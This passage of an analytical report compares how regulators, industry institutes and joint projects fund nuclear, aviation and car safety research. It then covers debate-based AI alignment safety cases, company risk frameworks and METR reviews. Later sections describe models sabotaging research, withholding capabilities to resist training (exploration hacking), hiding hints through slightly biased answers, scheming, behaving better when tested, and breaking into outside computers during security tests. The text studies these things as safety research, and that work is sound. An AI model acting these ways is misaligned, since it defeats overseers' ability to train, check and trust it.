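| 2025, budget | $37.6 million | $22.9 million | $60.5 million |
| 2025, spent | $45.0 million | $20.4 million | $65.4 million |
| 2026, budget | $42.6 million | $19.1 million | $61.7 million |
| 2027, request | $36.0 million | $14.7 million | $50.7 million |

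The NRC's 2027 budget request would cut reactor research by 18 per cent and the agency's whole budget by 8 per cent. Its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* shows research on operating reactors falling from $59.8 million in 2024 to $37.6 million in 2025, but the 2024 figure included money left over from previous years, which makes the drop look larger than it was.

Research's share of the NRC's budget has fallen over the longer term. A 1986 report from the National Academies put the agency's research funding at about $108 million, a quarter of its budget, compared with about 6 per cent in 2026. The $108 million was also slightly more than half of what the Energy Department spent on civilian nuclear research and development. Much of the NRC's research money had gone on large experiments that were ending anyway. The next year's cuts also fell mainly on research at the national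 laboratories, according to *1987 NRC budget*.

The Energy Department now spends far more. It has requested $87.4 million for 2027 for accident-tolerant fuels alone, which should withstand overheating for longer, according to a Department of Energy budget table. The NRC has requested much less than that for all its reactor research. The department's Office of Nuclear Energy has requested $1.5 billion in total, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* (2026), although that also pays for laboratories and demonstration reactors.

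The NRC says it is cutting research on operating reactors to concentrate on high-priority work. The commissioners also told staff to narrow research on new reactors and move resources into licensing. The reductions affect work on computer models, cyber security, microreactors, fusion, and bearings that isolate a plant from earthquakes. Some of this work would have prepared the agency for designs it has not yet had to review. Spending on licensing new reactors would rise by $3.3 million.

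Taxpayers would save little from the cut to research on operating reactors, because fees from plant owners pay for most of that research. The owners would save about $70,000 per reactor. The NRC also wants to end its funding for the University Nuclear Leadership Program, which received $12.4 million in 2026. Taxpayers would get that saving, because the law excludes university research and grants from the fees.

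Licensees can still influence what the agency studies. Its staff had instructions to consider research topics suggested by industry. In March 1997 they met company representatives to discuss joint work and a draft list of the skills the agency should keep (NRC, 1998). A few years later, an NRC panel on the future of its research included people from industry, universities, Congress and the public. Asking industry for ideas is sensible, provided the agency can still fund research into questions that industry would prefer not to investigate.

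### The utilities' own institute

American utilities also pay for research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit. EPRI's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 report $184.4 million of spending on nuclear work, three times the NRC's budget for reactor research in 2026. The figure has changed little since 2023, when it was $182.5 million.

The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because EPRI has members in more than 38 countries besides the United States and its nuclear work includes maintenance, training and the construction of new plants. EPRI also isn't purely an industry body, since its members include some government agencies and regulators. It received $67.3 million in government contracts and grants across all its programmes in 2025, nearly double the 2024 figure.

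EPRI's members choose to join, so it has to show them that membership is worth the money. Its *Nuclear Sector Value Briefing* (2025), which it sent to members before its advisory meetings, mostly describes savings. In one project, engineers showed that the motorised actuators that open and close valves could generally run above their rated force for more than 2,000 cycles. One American fleet saved $24 million by postponing replacements. In another project, software cut a four-day analysis of reactor vessel inspections to about three hours.

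These projects can also improve safety, because faster inspections can reduce workers' exposure to radiation and knowing when a part will wear out helps prevent failures. But a utility has more reason to pay for research that might let it keep a valve longer than to look for a hazard that would force every plant to buy new valves. The savings figures came from the members, and EPRI did not check them.

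Shared research can make approval easier for later applicants. EPRI wrote a report on TRISO fuel, which consists of uranium particles in several protective coatings. A reactor developer cited the report in its application to the NRC for a construction permit, so it didn't have to assemble the same evidence again. The agency accepted the fuel section without technical questions. But if the report contains a mistake, every applicant that relies on it may repeat the mistake.

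Outsiders can't always see this research for free. EPRI earns some of its income by selling reports, and members with multi-year contracts receive credits to buy them. The NRC publishes most of its research, but it can't publish an applicant's trade secrets.

### Ten countries share a reactor

Large experiments can be too expensive for either a regulator or an industry to pay for alone. By 1980 LOFT, the Idaho test reactor, had finished most of its planned programme and cost $50 million a year to run. The NRC's outside advisers recommended closing it within about two years unless someone else would help pay. LOFT's managers negotiated with other governments one at a time, but this didn't produce a workable project. In 1982 the Energy Department asked the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, to organise one.

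Nine countries held the first formal meeting in February 1983, and Spain joined the next year. OECD LOFT Project gives the agreed budget as $91.2 million for eight tests. The American participants were the Energy Department (the promoter), the NRC (the regulator) and EPRI (the industry). A management board approved the programme and the annual budget, and a group of specialists planned the tests. Each member could send up to three experts to Idaho.

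Members used the tests to answer their own questions. The NRC ran a large-break test under conditions close to those in its licensing rule, while Britain requested one based on the emergency cooling planned for Sizewell. Italy designed a small-break test that uncovered the core. West Germany led the first test of how radioactive material escapes from damaged fuel. The group dropped a proposed test of broken steam generator tubes because LOFT probably couldn't reproduce the accident well.

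In 1984 the cost was at risk of passing $100 million, and several members were already struggling to pay their share. To stay within budget, the members gave up some instruments and some examination of the damaged fuel. They also took over much of the computer analysis from the American contractor. For most tests, one member compared the calculations that different members had made independently. EPRI did this for the last and most severe test. The members took on the extra work to save money, but it also meant that more of them studied the data closely.

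The main attraction of a joint experiment is that a regulator and a company can agree on the test conditions and instruments in advance, receive the same measurements, and analyse them separately. Neither can later dismiss the other's results by blaming a badly designed test rig. They can still disagree about what the results mean for a full-size plant, as LOFT's members did about the early cooling of the core.

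Members also needed good computer codes to interpret the shared data. The NRC wanted to release its newest versions only to countries that agreed to send back analyses of experiments. Some members had expected simpler access, but all of them had reached agreements by July 1984. The project eventually made its reports and measurements available to researchers in other countries too.

The members had expected that stopping the coolant pumps early in a small-break accident would leave more water in the core than stopping them late. In a pair of tests, the lowest amount of water was very similar either way, because steam and water had separated in the pipe near the break. The codes hadn't predicted this well, and their developers changed them.

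A joint experiment also gives everyone the same flawed data when something goes wrong. In the first fuel-damage test, a gas bubble left in a pipe pushed water into the reactor too soon, and only 8 of the 22 specially prepared fuel rods burst. The group could not easily repeat the test, since each one was expensive and the reactor was about to close. Members also have to bargain over the design, and this group was still changing the conditions of the last test in May 1985, two months before running it. Afterwards the group had to find another $3.5 million to examine the damaged fuel properly.

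### Aircraft and cars

In the 2024 fiscal year, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) $280 million for research, engineering and development, including work on subjects such as weather, noise and emissions. The money came from a trust fund financed by taxes on air tickets, freight and fuel. Passengers therefore pay much of the cost, so aircraft manufacturers have less direct interest in the size of this budget than reactor owners have in the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

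Manufacturers spend much more on research and development than the FAA does. Boeing alone reported $3.8 billion in 2024, nearly fourteen times the FAA's research budget. Most of this goes to product development, and outsiders can't easily tell how much counts as safety research. FAA funding can still matter when it supports research that manufacturers have neglected. For example, the agency's experiments on oxygen in fuel tanks led to a protection system that the industry had considered impractical.

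The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration received $223 million in 2024 for vehicle safety, but this had to cover rulemaking and defect investigations as well as research. Carmakers run most of the tests and keep most of the data.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) can check cars independently because insurers pay for it. Insurers lose money when cars crash, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses that the official tests miss. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. Of the first 11 models tested, only three earned one of the top two ratings.

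Carmakers strengthened their designs, but some strengthened only the side the institute tested. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side. Only one would have earned the top rating for the passenger side. The institute then added a passenger-side test. The institute cannot refuse approval, but buyers consider its ratings, so carmakers respond to its choice of test much as they would to a regulation.

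Companies and the German government shared the cost of PEGASUS, a project on testing automated cars. The companies supplied recordings and engineers that a government laboratory would have struggled to obtain. They also had products to release, which probably helps explain why the project focused on a motorway pilot.

The amounts below cover different activities and periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

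| Programme | Who pays | Amount | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC reactor research | Mostly licensees, through compulsory fees | $61.7 million in 2026 | The agency, within limits set by Congress |
| EPRI nuclear work | Mostly utilities that choose to join | $184.4 million in 2025 | EPRI and its members |
| OECD LOFT | Ten countries | $91.2 million for eight tests | The members jointly |
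| FAA research | Mostly air travellers, through taxes | $280 million in 2024 | The agency and Congress |
| US vehicle safety, including enforcement | Taxpayers | $223 million in 2024 | The agency and Congress |
| PEGASUS | Companies and the German government | €34.5 million over the project | The partners and the ministry |

### Do funders change the findings?

Reviewers have compared many drug trials and found that those funded by manufacturers more often report results that favour the product. There is little similar evidence for reactors, aircraft and cars, because researchers have few pairs of similar studies with different funders. Large experiments are rare, companies keep many of their own results private, and regulators and firms often share the same data.

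Waymo and the insurers' institute have each estimated how far Waymo's driverless cars reduce injury crashes, and their estimates are almost the same. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different periods and used different methods, and both relied on mileage published by Waymo.

In the dispute over the Darlington shutdown software, however, the regulator's consultant and the utility disagreed about what the mathematical checks had found, and each side reached the conclusion that suited its earlier position. We can't tell from one case how much funding influenced those conclusions, since the consultant had also criticised the software before the checks began. Regulators have reputations to protect too, so a study they pay for isn't automatically neutral.

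Funding has a more visible effect on which questions researchers study. EPRI's briefing emphasises work that saves its members money, and the NRC is moving resources from preparing for future designs to the applications it has to process. These examples are not a systematic study, but they suggest that someone looking for bias should check which experiments nobody ran, as well as whether the published ones are correct.

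### Industry knowledge and independent capacity

Companies have good reasons to do most of the research themselves. They own the equipment, keep the maintenance records, and are often the first to see a part fail. They can also change the design when a test goes badly. EPRI says that operators of more than 80 per cent of the world's reactors take part in its meetings, so a plant can learn about a problem at another plant before it has the same one. EPRI also keeps about $20 million worth of samples that the industry uses to show that its inspection methods meet federal requirements. A regulator that tried to duplicate this work would spend a lot of money and probably still know less about the plants.

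The argument for independent research is that companies have little reason to fund studies that could count against them. The NRC's study of chemicals in reactor sumps created new work for plant owners, and it might have started much later if they had controlled the budget. A regulator also needs its own experts to recognise when a company has tested the wrong conditions, and it can't replace them quickly, even with more money. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said at the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months, including senior specialists, and hired only 59.

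Who controls the money seems to matter more than who provides it. Reactor owners pay for much of the work at both the NRC and EPRI, but at the NRC they pay a compulsory fee and don't choose the projects. Similarly, nuclear operators in Britain conduct or pay for most research on their own plants, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation can commission further work and charge them for it.

Fees stop companies that dislike a regulator's questions from cutting its funding, but the government can still cut it. The NRC needs Congress to approve its spending, even when licensees will cover the bill. Finland has gone further towards separating research funding from government spending decisions. Since 2004, its nuclear operators have had to pay into a state fund for safety research, in proportion to the thermal power of their reactors. The fund is meant to keep experts available to the authorities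 if an unforeseen safety problem appears. The researchers must be free to publish their results, and the work can't benefit only one operator. Operators help steer the programme alongside the regulator, so they still influence what is studied, but they can't stop paying because they dislike the results.

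## How safety cases set research questions in AI alignment

The UK AI Security Institute funds AI safety research but doesn't license AI. In May 2025 its alignment team announced that it would use safety case sketches to choose what to fund. The team started with debate, a training method in which AI systems criticise each other's answers.

### From a proposal to a grant

In its post on the agenda, UK AISI explains that the most useful alignment research depends on what other people are doing, which is hard for any one group to see. Researchers therefore tend to pick problems with appealing theory or easy experiments, and neglect others that a complete solution would need. The team's method for finding the neglected ones has five steps:

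1. Take a proposal for aligning an AI system.
2. Sketch the safety case that a developer would make if the proposal worked.
3. Find the claims that have little or no evidence.
4. Restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, such as game theory or computational complexity.
5. Pay specialists in that field to solve it, even if they have never worked on alignment.

Many groups can then work at once. A complexity theorist can try to prove a theorem about debate while a psychologist studies the mistakes human judges make, and neither has to understand the whole safety case.

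Pfau's team hoped to prove that a training method produces honest systems if training goes far enough, and to show by experiment that it has gone that far (*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, 2025). The team calls such a proof an asymptotic guarantee. Pfau places this approach between testing a model on sets of questions, which can't cover every situation, and proving that a model always behaves safely, which seems too hard.

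### The debate sketch

Developers often train an AI system by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. This stops working when people can't tell which answers are good. In a method called debate, a second AI system looks for flaws in the first one's answer, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. Researchers hope that people can settle a narrow dispute even when the original question is too hard for them.

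*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a long program, and the other claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one of the steps, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a library the company uses. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

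In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined a company using a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. The system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper, and then the company resets the data centre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The developer has to defend four claims.

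| Claim | Evidence needed | Main gaps in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate well | Signs that training has finished, and that the system didn't hold back | Nobody knew how to rule out holding back |
| Debating well means giving correct answers | A proof about the rules of the debate, and trials of human judges | Arguments too complicated to refute, and judges' consistent mistakes |
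| The system stays accurate in use | Continued training on the same reward | Doesn't work where a few mistakes could do great harm |
| A few wrong answers can't cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Subtly misleading work, and coordination between runs |

The fourth claim depends on a calculation of the average number of bad actions per run, which doesn't limit the number in any single run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes 2,000 actions in each run, that one in 1,000 is bad, and that sabotage takes at least 20 bad actions in one run. The system would average two bad actions per run and look safe, but it could behave perfectly in nine runs and take 20 bad actions in the tenth. Buhl and colleagues want the company to isolate the runs from one another, but a system could still pick the bad run at random. The company would then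 depend on its extra debates about each finished paper to catch the sabotage.

Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could turn their sketch of a safety case based on debate into a strong argument with the techniques of 2025. Their diagram of it had a box for each piece of evidence, and they left two boxes blank. Experiments on debate had also produced mixed results. Debate had made judges more accurate when the debaters could see information that the judges couldn't, but this hadn't carried over to cases where debaters and judges knew much the same.

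### Arguments too complicated to refute

A complete debate would cover every argument and every reply. To save time, the debaters follow one branch, splitting a claim into subclaims and arguing about one of them. In earlier versions of debate, the opponent chose which subclaim to challenge.

A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of them false. The opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it in a realistic amount of time. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in early experiments on debate. It undermines the second claim, because the winning strategy may be dishonest.

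This gap led complexity theorists to ask whether anyone could design a debate that an honest system wins without doing far more computation than its opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues answered with prover-estimator debate, which gives the two systems different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find a mistake, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing from an argument that nobody can follow.

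Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest Alice can also win, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent subclaims all being true. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90 per cent chance. If Bob puts each at 99 per cent instead, the conclusion's chance falls to about 37 per cent, and Alice will struggle to show that any one of his figures is wrong. She does better with overlapping evidence, such as many tests of the same program, because doubt about one test then has little effect on the conclusion.

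An early version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong. Three theorists from the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026. AISI wanted this kind of help from other fields, since the theorists could repair the theorem without having to defend the rest of the safety case.

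The proof fills much of this gap in theory, but it makes another gap more important. One of the two blank boxes in the sketch was whether small errors would change the conclusion, and it is still unclear how often real research questions have stable arguments. When they don't, the debate rejects Alice's argument even if she is right. That is the safer mistake, but a system that rejects most good research wouldn't be very useful. Prover-estimator debate also has no rule to stop a debater from using a word in different senses in different subclaims.

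### Models that avoid learning

The first claim in the sketch is that training has taught the system to debate as well as it can. Developers normally judge this by watching its reward rise and then level off. But the reward also levels off if the system deliberately avoids its best moves.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it can avoid learning a behavior by never trying it. In one common method, the model tries a task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the model learns nothing. A model trained to debate might be able to make a winning counterargument but withhold it to keep people from hearing it, and training then can't reinforce that argument. Researchers call this kind of withholding exploration hacking.

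Buhl and colleagues wanted an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that a model isn't giving up large rewards by leaving strategies untried, but admitted they didn't know how to get one. Stating the gap this way helps because researchers only have to find out whether the model could have earned more reward, rather than define or detect scheming in general.

The team turned this into several smaller problems:

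- **Learning theory:** when does training that has stopped improving really reach the best strategy? Existing proofs mostly assume a simpler kind of problem than training a neural network. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* invites research on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.
- **Interpretability,** the study of what happens inside a model: can researchers find a nearby input on which a well-behaved model would behave badly?
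- **Experiments on debaters:** if Bob gets more training while Alice stays fixed, does Alice start losing? If she doesn't, she probably wasn't holding back.
- **Test models:** can researchers build models that hold back on purpose, and then catch them?

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) worked on the last of these in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained language models to underperform deliberately on certain technical tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the hidden ability. Some models resisted this training while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers could detect these models by monitoring their reasoning or actions, or by adding random noise to their weights. Training them to imitate good solutions quickly restored the ability.

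These results are encouraging for simple cases, but the researchers had taught the models their strategies. A model that developed its own might be harder to catch. The most effective remedy also needs examples of good solutions. Debate is meant for questions that people can't answer, so those examples may not exist.

Jang and colleagues also tested leading models that nobody had trained to hold back. When they had enough information about their training, some of these models reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration, and they did so more often when they got that information indirectly from their surroundings. They were much better at reasoning about such a strategy than at carrying it out. That makes the gap less urgent for those models but doesn't provide the guarantee the sketch needs.

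### Correct answers with a hidden purpose

The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a system can give correct answers and still pursue an aim of its own by choosing which true things to mention and how to present them.

In an older form of debate, one system repeatedly estimates probabilities and the judge tolerates small errors. If the correct probability is 50 per cent, the system could report slightly more to hint at one answer to an unrelated question, or slightly less to hint at the other. A single report reveals almost nothing, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and a small enough shift doesn't affect who wins. Holland and colleagues proposed checking for persistent errors in the same direction over several rounds, which limits such hints but doesn't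 eliminate them.

AISI had partly anticipated this. Its 2025 list of problems included "unexploitable search", a way of choosing among many acceptable answers so that a model can't favour the ones that serve a hidden goal. Holland and colleagues have made the problem more precise for one kind of debate. Their result means that a developer could prove the second claim in full without showing that the system's advice is safe to follow.

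### The money and the results by late 2026

AISI launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on problems like these, offering up to £1 million per project. Its partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. GovConExec reported in February 2026 that the first grants had gone to 60 projects in eight countries and that a second round would open that summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project on average. Applications have closed, and AISI thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

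The grants cover much more than debate. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced funding for two of its researchers' projects on making advanced AI more trustworthy and secure. Most grantees have had less than a year to work, so it is too early to judge the project by its results.

Some of the people behind the method have since left AISI. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, announced a new non-profit, Resolution, with Pfau, other members of the alignment team and researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies learning theory to alignment. Resolution plans to pursue several theories at once because its founders know of none that is highly likely to succeed alone. Debate is one of these, but the founders warn that it is useless if practical training can't reach the honest strategies that the theory describes. The first claim of the 2025 sketch is that training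 can reach them, and there is still not adequate evidence for it.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that its first funder has promised $108 million, and another $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. The $108 million alone is about three times what the Alignment Project awarded. Resolution will pass a small amount on to outside researchers but expects to do most of the work itself, because its founders think separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. This departs from AISI's plan of handing out self-contained problems.

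They also want AI to do much of the research, and they cite its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as evidence that this is becoming possible. AI doesn't yet seem to have closed any of the main gaps in the debate sketch, perhaps partly because several of them aren't ready for a theorem prover. AISI's list includes defining "honesty" and "unexploitable search", and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. If so, the fourth step of the method, restating a gap precisely, becomes more valuable as AI gets better at the fifth.

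Researchers have not fully closed any gap in the sketch. They have narrowed the obfuscated arguments problem to a question about stability. They have test models for exploration hacking but no guarantee against it, and they have found a further problem with relying on correct answers.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that people writing safety cases for AI use the term but leave out much of the practice. Safety engineers begin by listing the ways a system could cause harm, then try to remove each hazard or reduce its risk, and keep records until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly concern whether to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not because it passed a test.

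The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism, since its main evidence is about how developers train the system, and training continues while the system is in use. The complaint about hazards is harder to answer. Buhl and colleagues named three threats (sabotaged research, malicious code hidden in the results, and the system's escape from the data centre) but worked through only the first. This matters when a safety case guides research, because researchers can find gaps only under the hazards the case includes. American reactor researchers neglected small leaks for years because licensing started from a large one.

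### Will companies ever write these safety cases?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that companies probably won't produce convincing safety cases in time. He assumed that within four years companies would build AI that outperforms top human experts, and he put the chance that they would make a high-assurance safety case for it at under 20 per cent. He took high assurance to mean something like a 0.25 per cent limit on the total risk of existential catastrophe from a company's AI.

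One of Greenblatt's reasons is that a company would have to protect its model from the most capable state hackers. Another is that it would have to rule out scheming. He thought that even if the available evidence turned out well, he might still put the chance that a model was scheming at 3 per cent. The company would need further evidence strong enough to cut that roughly twelvefold. He also expected that a company unable to do this would carry on anyway, because a long pause would leave it unable to compete.

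This objection is strong against relying on safety cases to stop dangerous projects, but weaker against using them to choose research. Greenblatt allowed that an organisation might reasonably use them to direct its own safety work, though he was less enthusiastic about tests that would be useful only in a safety case. If a bad result wouldn't change what a company does, he would rather have research that produces clear evidence of danger or shows which safety techniques work best. Work on exploration hacking can do both, since a test that catches a model holding back is useful even if no one finishes the safety case.

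Greenblatt also worried that writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' judgement, because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. Safety engineers know this problem well from examples like the Nimrod aircraft. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, instead of defending a conclusion at the end. The debate sketch also has some protection, because its diagram includes "defeaters", statements that would undermine the evidence if true, and its authors had no product to get approved. A company writing about its own model would have more reason to leave a defeater out.

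### Would another proposal give different problems?

A commenter on AISI's post didn't expect debate to work but thought solving many of the listed problems would be useful anyway. The commenter noted that someone could equally start by asking how to get learning from human feedback to work, or AI systems that plan with a model of the world, which would lead to other subproblems. The commenter also thought some ideas on the list, such as consistent human error, were too broad to define first and solve later.

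In reply, a member of the team agreed that some of the results should be useful even without debate. The team member added that, after the exercise, exploration hacking seemed a larger share of the alignment problem than before. On human error, the team member proposed a narrower version of the problem, in which judges are wrong on a small, unknown fraction of questions and the aim is to design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that fraction could change the answer.

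Pfau had hoped that the same problems would come up if the team replaced debate with another method of supervising AI. That seems right for exploration hacking, which could affect any method that uses reinforcement learning, and for errors by human judges. Stability is much less likely to come up again, since it matters mainly because of how prover-estimator debate works. If debate fails, much of the work on stability may be wasted. The team could find out which problems are general by writing equally detailed sketches for rival proposals, then fund research on the gaps that recur.

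## When approval requirements guide research well, and how frontier AI compares

Approval requirements led to good research on emergency cooling and very little on small leaks. The histories of aircraft, reactors and cars suggest seven conditions that help explain the difference. The list is a judgement based on a few cases, and none of these industries always met all seven.

1. Somebody can refuse approval. Engineers checked Darlington's shutdown software mathematically because the Canadian regulator would not license the station otherwise.
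2. People agree on the hazard and on a limit they can measure. LOFT's engineers could compare every cladding temperature with 2,200°F.
3. Tests predict what happens in real use. A full-scale German reactor vessel gave much better evidence about lost cooling water than the nine-inch core that had started the dispute.
4. Designs stay the same long enough for research to finish. LOFT ran for nine years, and its results still applied to the plants operating at the end.
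5. Independent researchers have access. The NRC's own researchers studied chemicals in reactor sumps, which created new work for plant owners.
6. Findings can change the rules. The FAA wrote the oxygen levels from its experiments into its fuel-tank rule.
7. Companies share what goes wrong. A valve stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months before the accident at Three Mile Island, and nobody sent the other plants new instructions.

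### Duties without a licence

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, works much like a means of compliance. A company that signs it writes a safety framework, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, reports serious incidents, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, but doesn't have to wait for the office to approve that report. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies and make them restrict or withdraw a model, which is closer to recalling a car than to licensing a reactor.

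California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Under both laws, the state can penalize a company for breaking the commitments in its framework, but the company largely chooses those commitments itself.

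A company can also weaken its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Calvin, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic also wrote a second, weaker framework that contains nothing binding about models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

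Companies sometimes hold back even when no regulator requires it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety. But the companies themselves decide when to slow down and when to resume.

In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the argument relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released the model in question, Claude Opus 4.6. METR could only publish its objections and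 expect Anthropic to revise the report, whereas a nuclear inspector could have held up a licence until the applicant produced a better argument.

### What counts as too dangerous?

California's law defines a catastrophic risk by its outcome, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. That outcome is clear enough after a disaster, but engineers can't measure it beforehand. Reactor regulators had the same difficulty and used cladding temperature as a stand-in, but nobody has found a comparable stand-in for alignment.

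Anthropic grades its risks in words. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company raised, from "very low" to "low", its estimate of the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. It did so because its models had broken into outside computers during security tests. Changing the estimate after bad news is a good sign, but a researcher can't tell from the words what measurement would have justified "moderate".

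One of the company's thresholds is numerical. It expects self-improving AI to become a concern once AI has doubled the pace of progress from what it was before AI began to help. In August Anthropic reported that it had not reached this point, though it was less confident about that judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two groups had access to much of the same private data, but they could not settle whether the threshold had been crossed because there is no agreed way to measure the pace of research.

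The hazards are also unsettled. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops and internal discussions but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that most company claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

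### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was the nearest thing to a confirmatory check on these claims. It examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out that argument much like a safety case, in eight main claims. One is that the models probably can't do much harm in secret. Another is that severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from kinds of misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appear only in particular situations.

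Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because alignment training or safeguards had been shown to work. They thought the report was far from confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The argument from limited capability weakens as models become more capable, so claims of low risk will soon have to rely more on evidence about training and safeguards.

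The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. The internal report contained examples missing from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They could not check what Anthropic had left out of the internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

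The NRC's staff can rerun an accident analysis with their own computer code and assumptions. The October review was closer to an inspector's careful reading of a safety case. It could find weak reasoning, but it couldn't produce a new measurement that contradicted the applicant's.

METR had much more access for a second study that autumn, on how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that, to avoid helping rival developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Other scientists therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

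Some critics don't think METR is independent enough to earn that trust. Amodei has promised to embed outside evaluators such as METR in Anthropic, with access similar to an employee's, and has compared them to bank supervisors. Gyges replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small and too close to the company socially, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic for money as a commercial auditor would, since at least one of its 2026 assessments was unpaid. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

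*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such checks. It places the best current practice at the lowest level, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so better auditing is itself a research problem. Three of the paper's many contributors work at METR, which makes the low rating more convincing.

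### When a model recognises the test

A reactor behaves the same way whether or not engineers are testing it, but a language model may detect signs in its instructions or surroundings that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test makes it look safer than it is.

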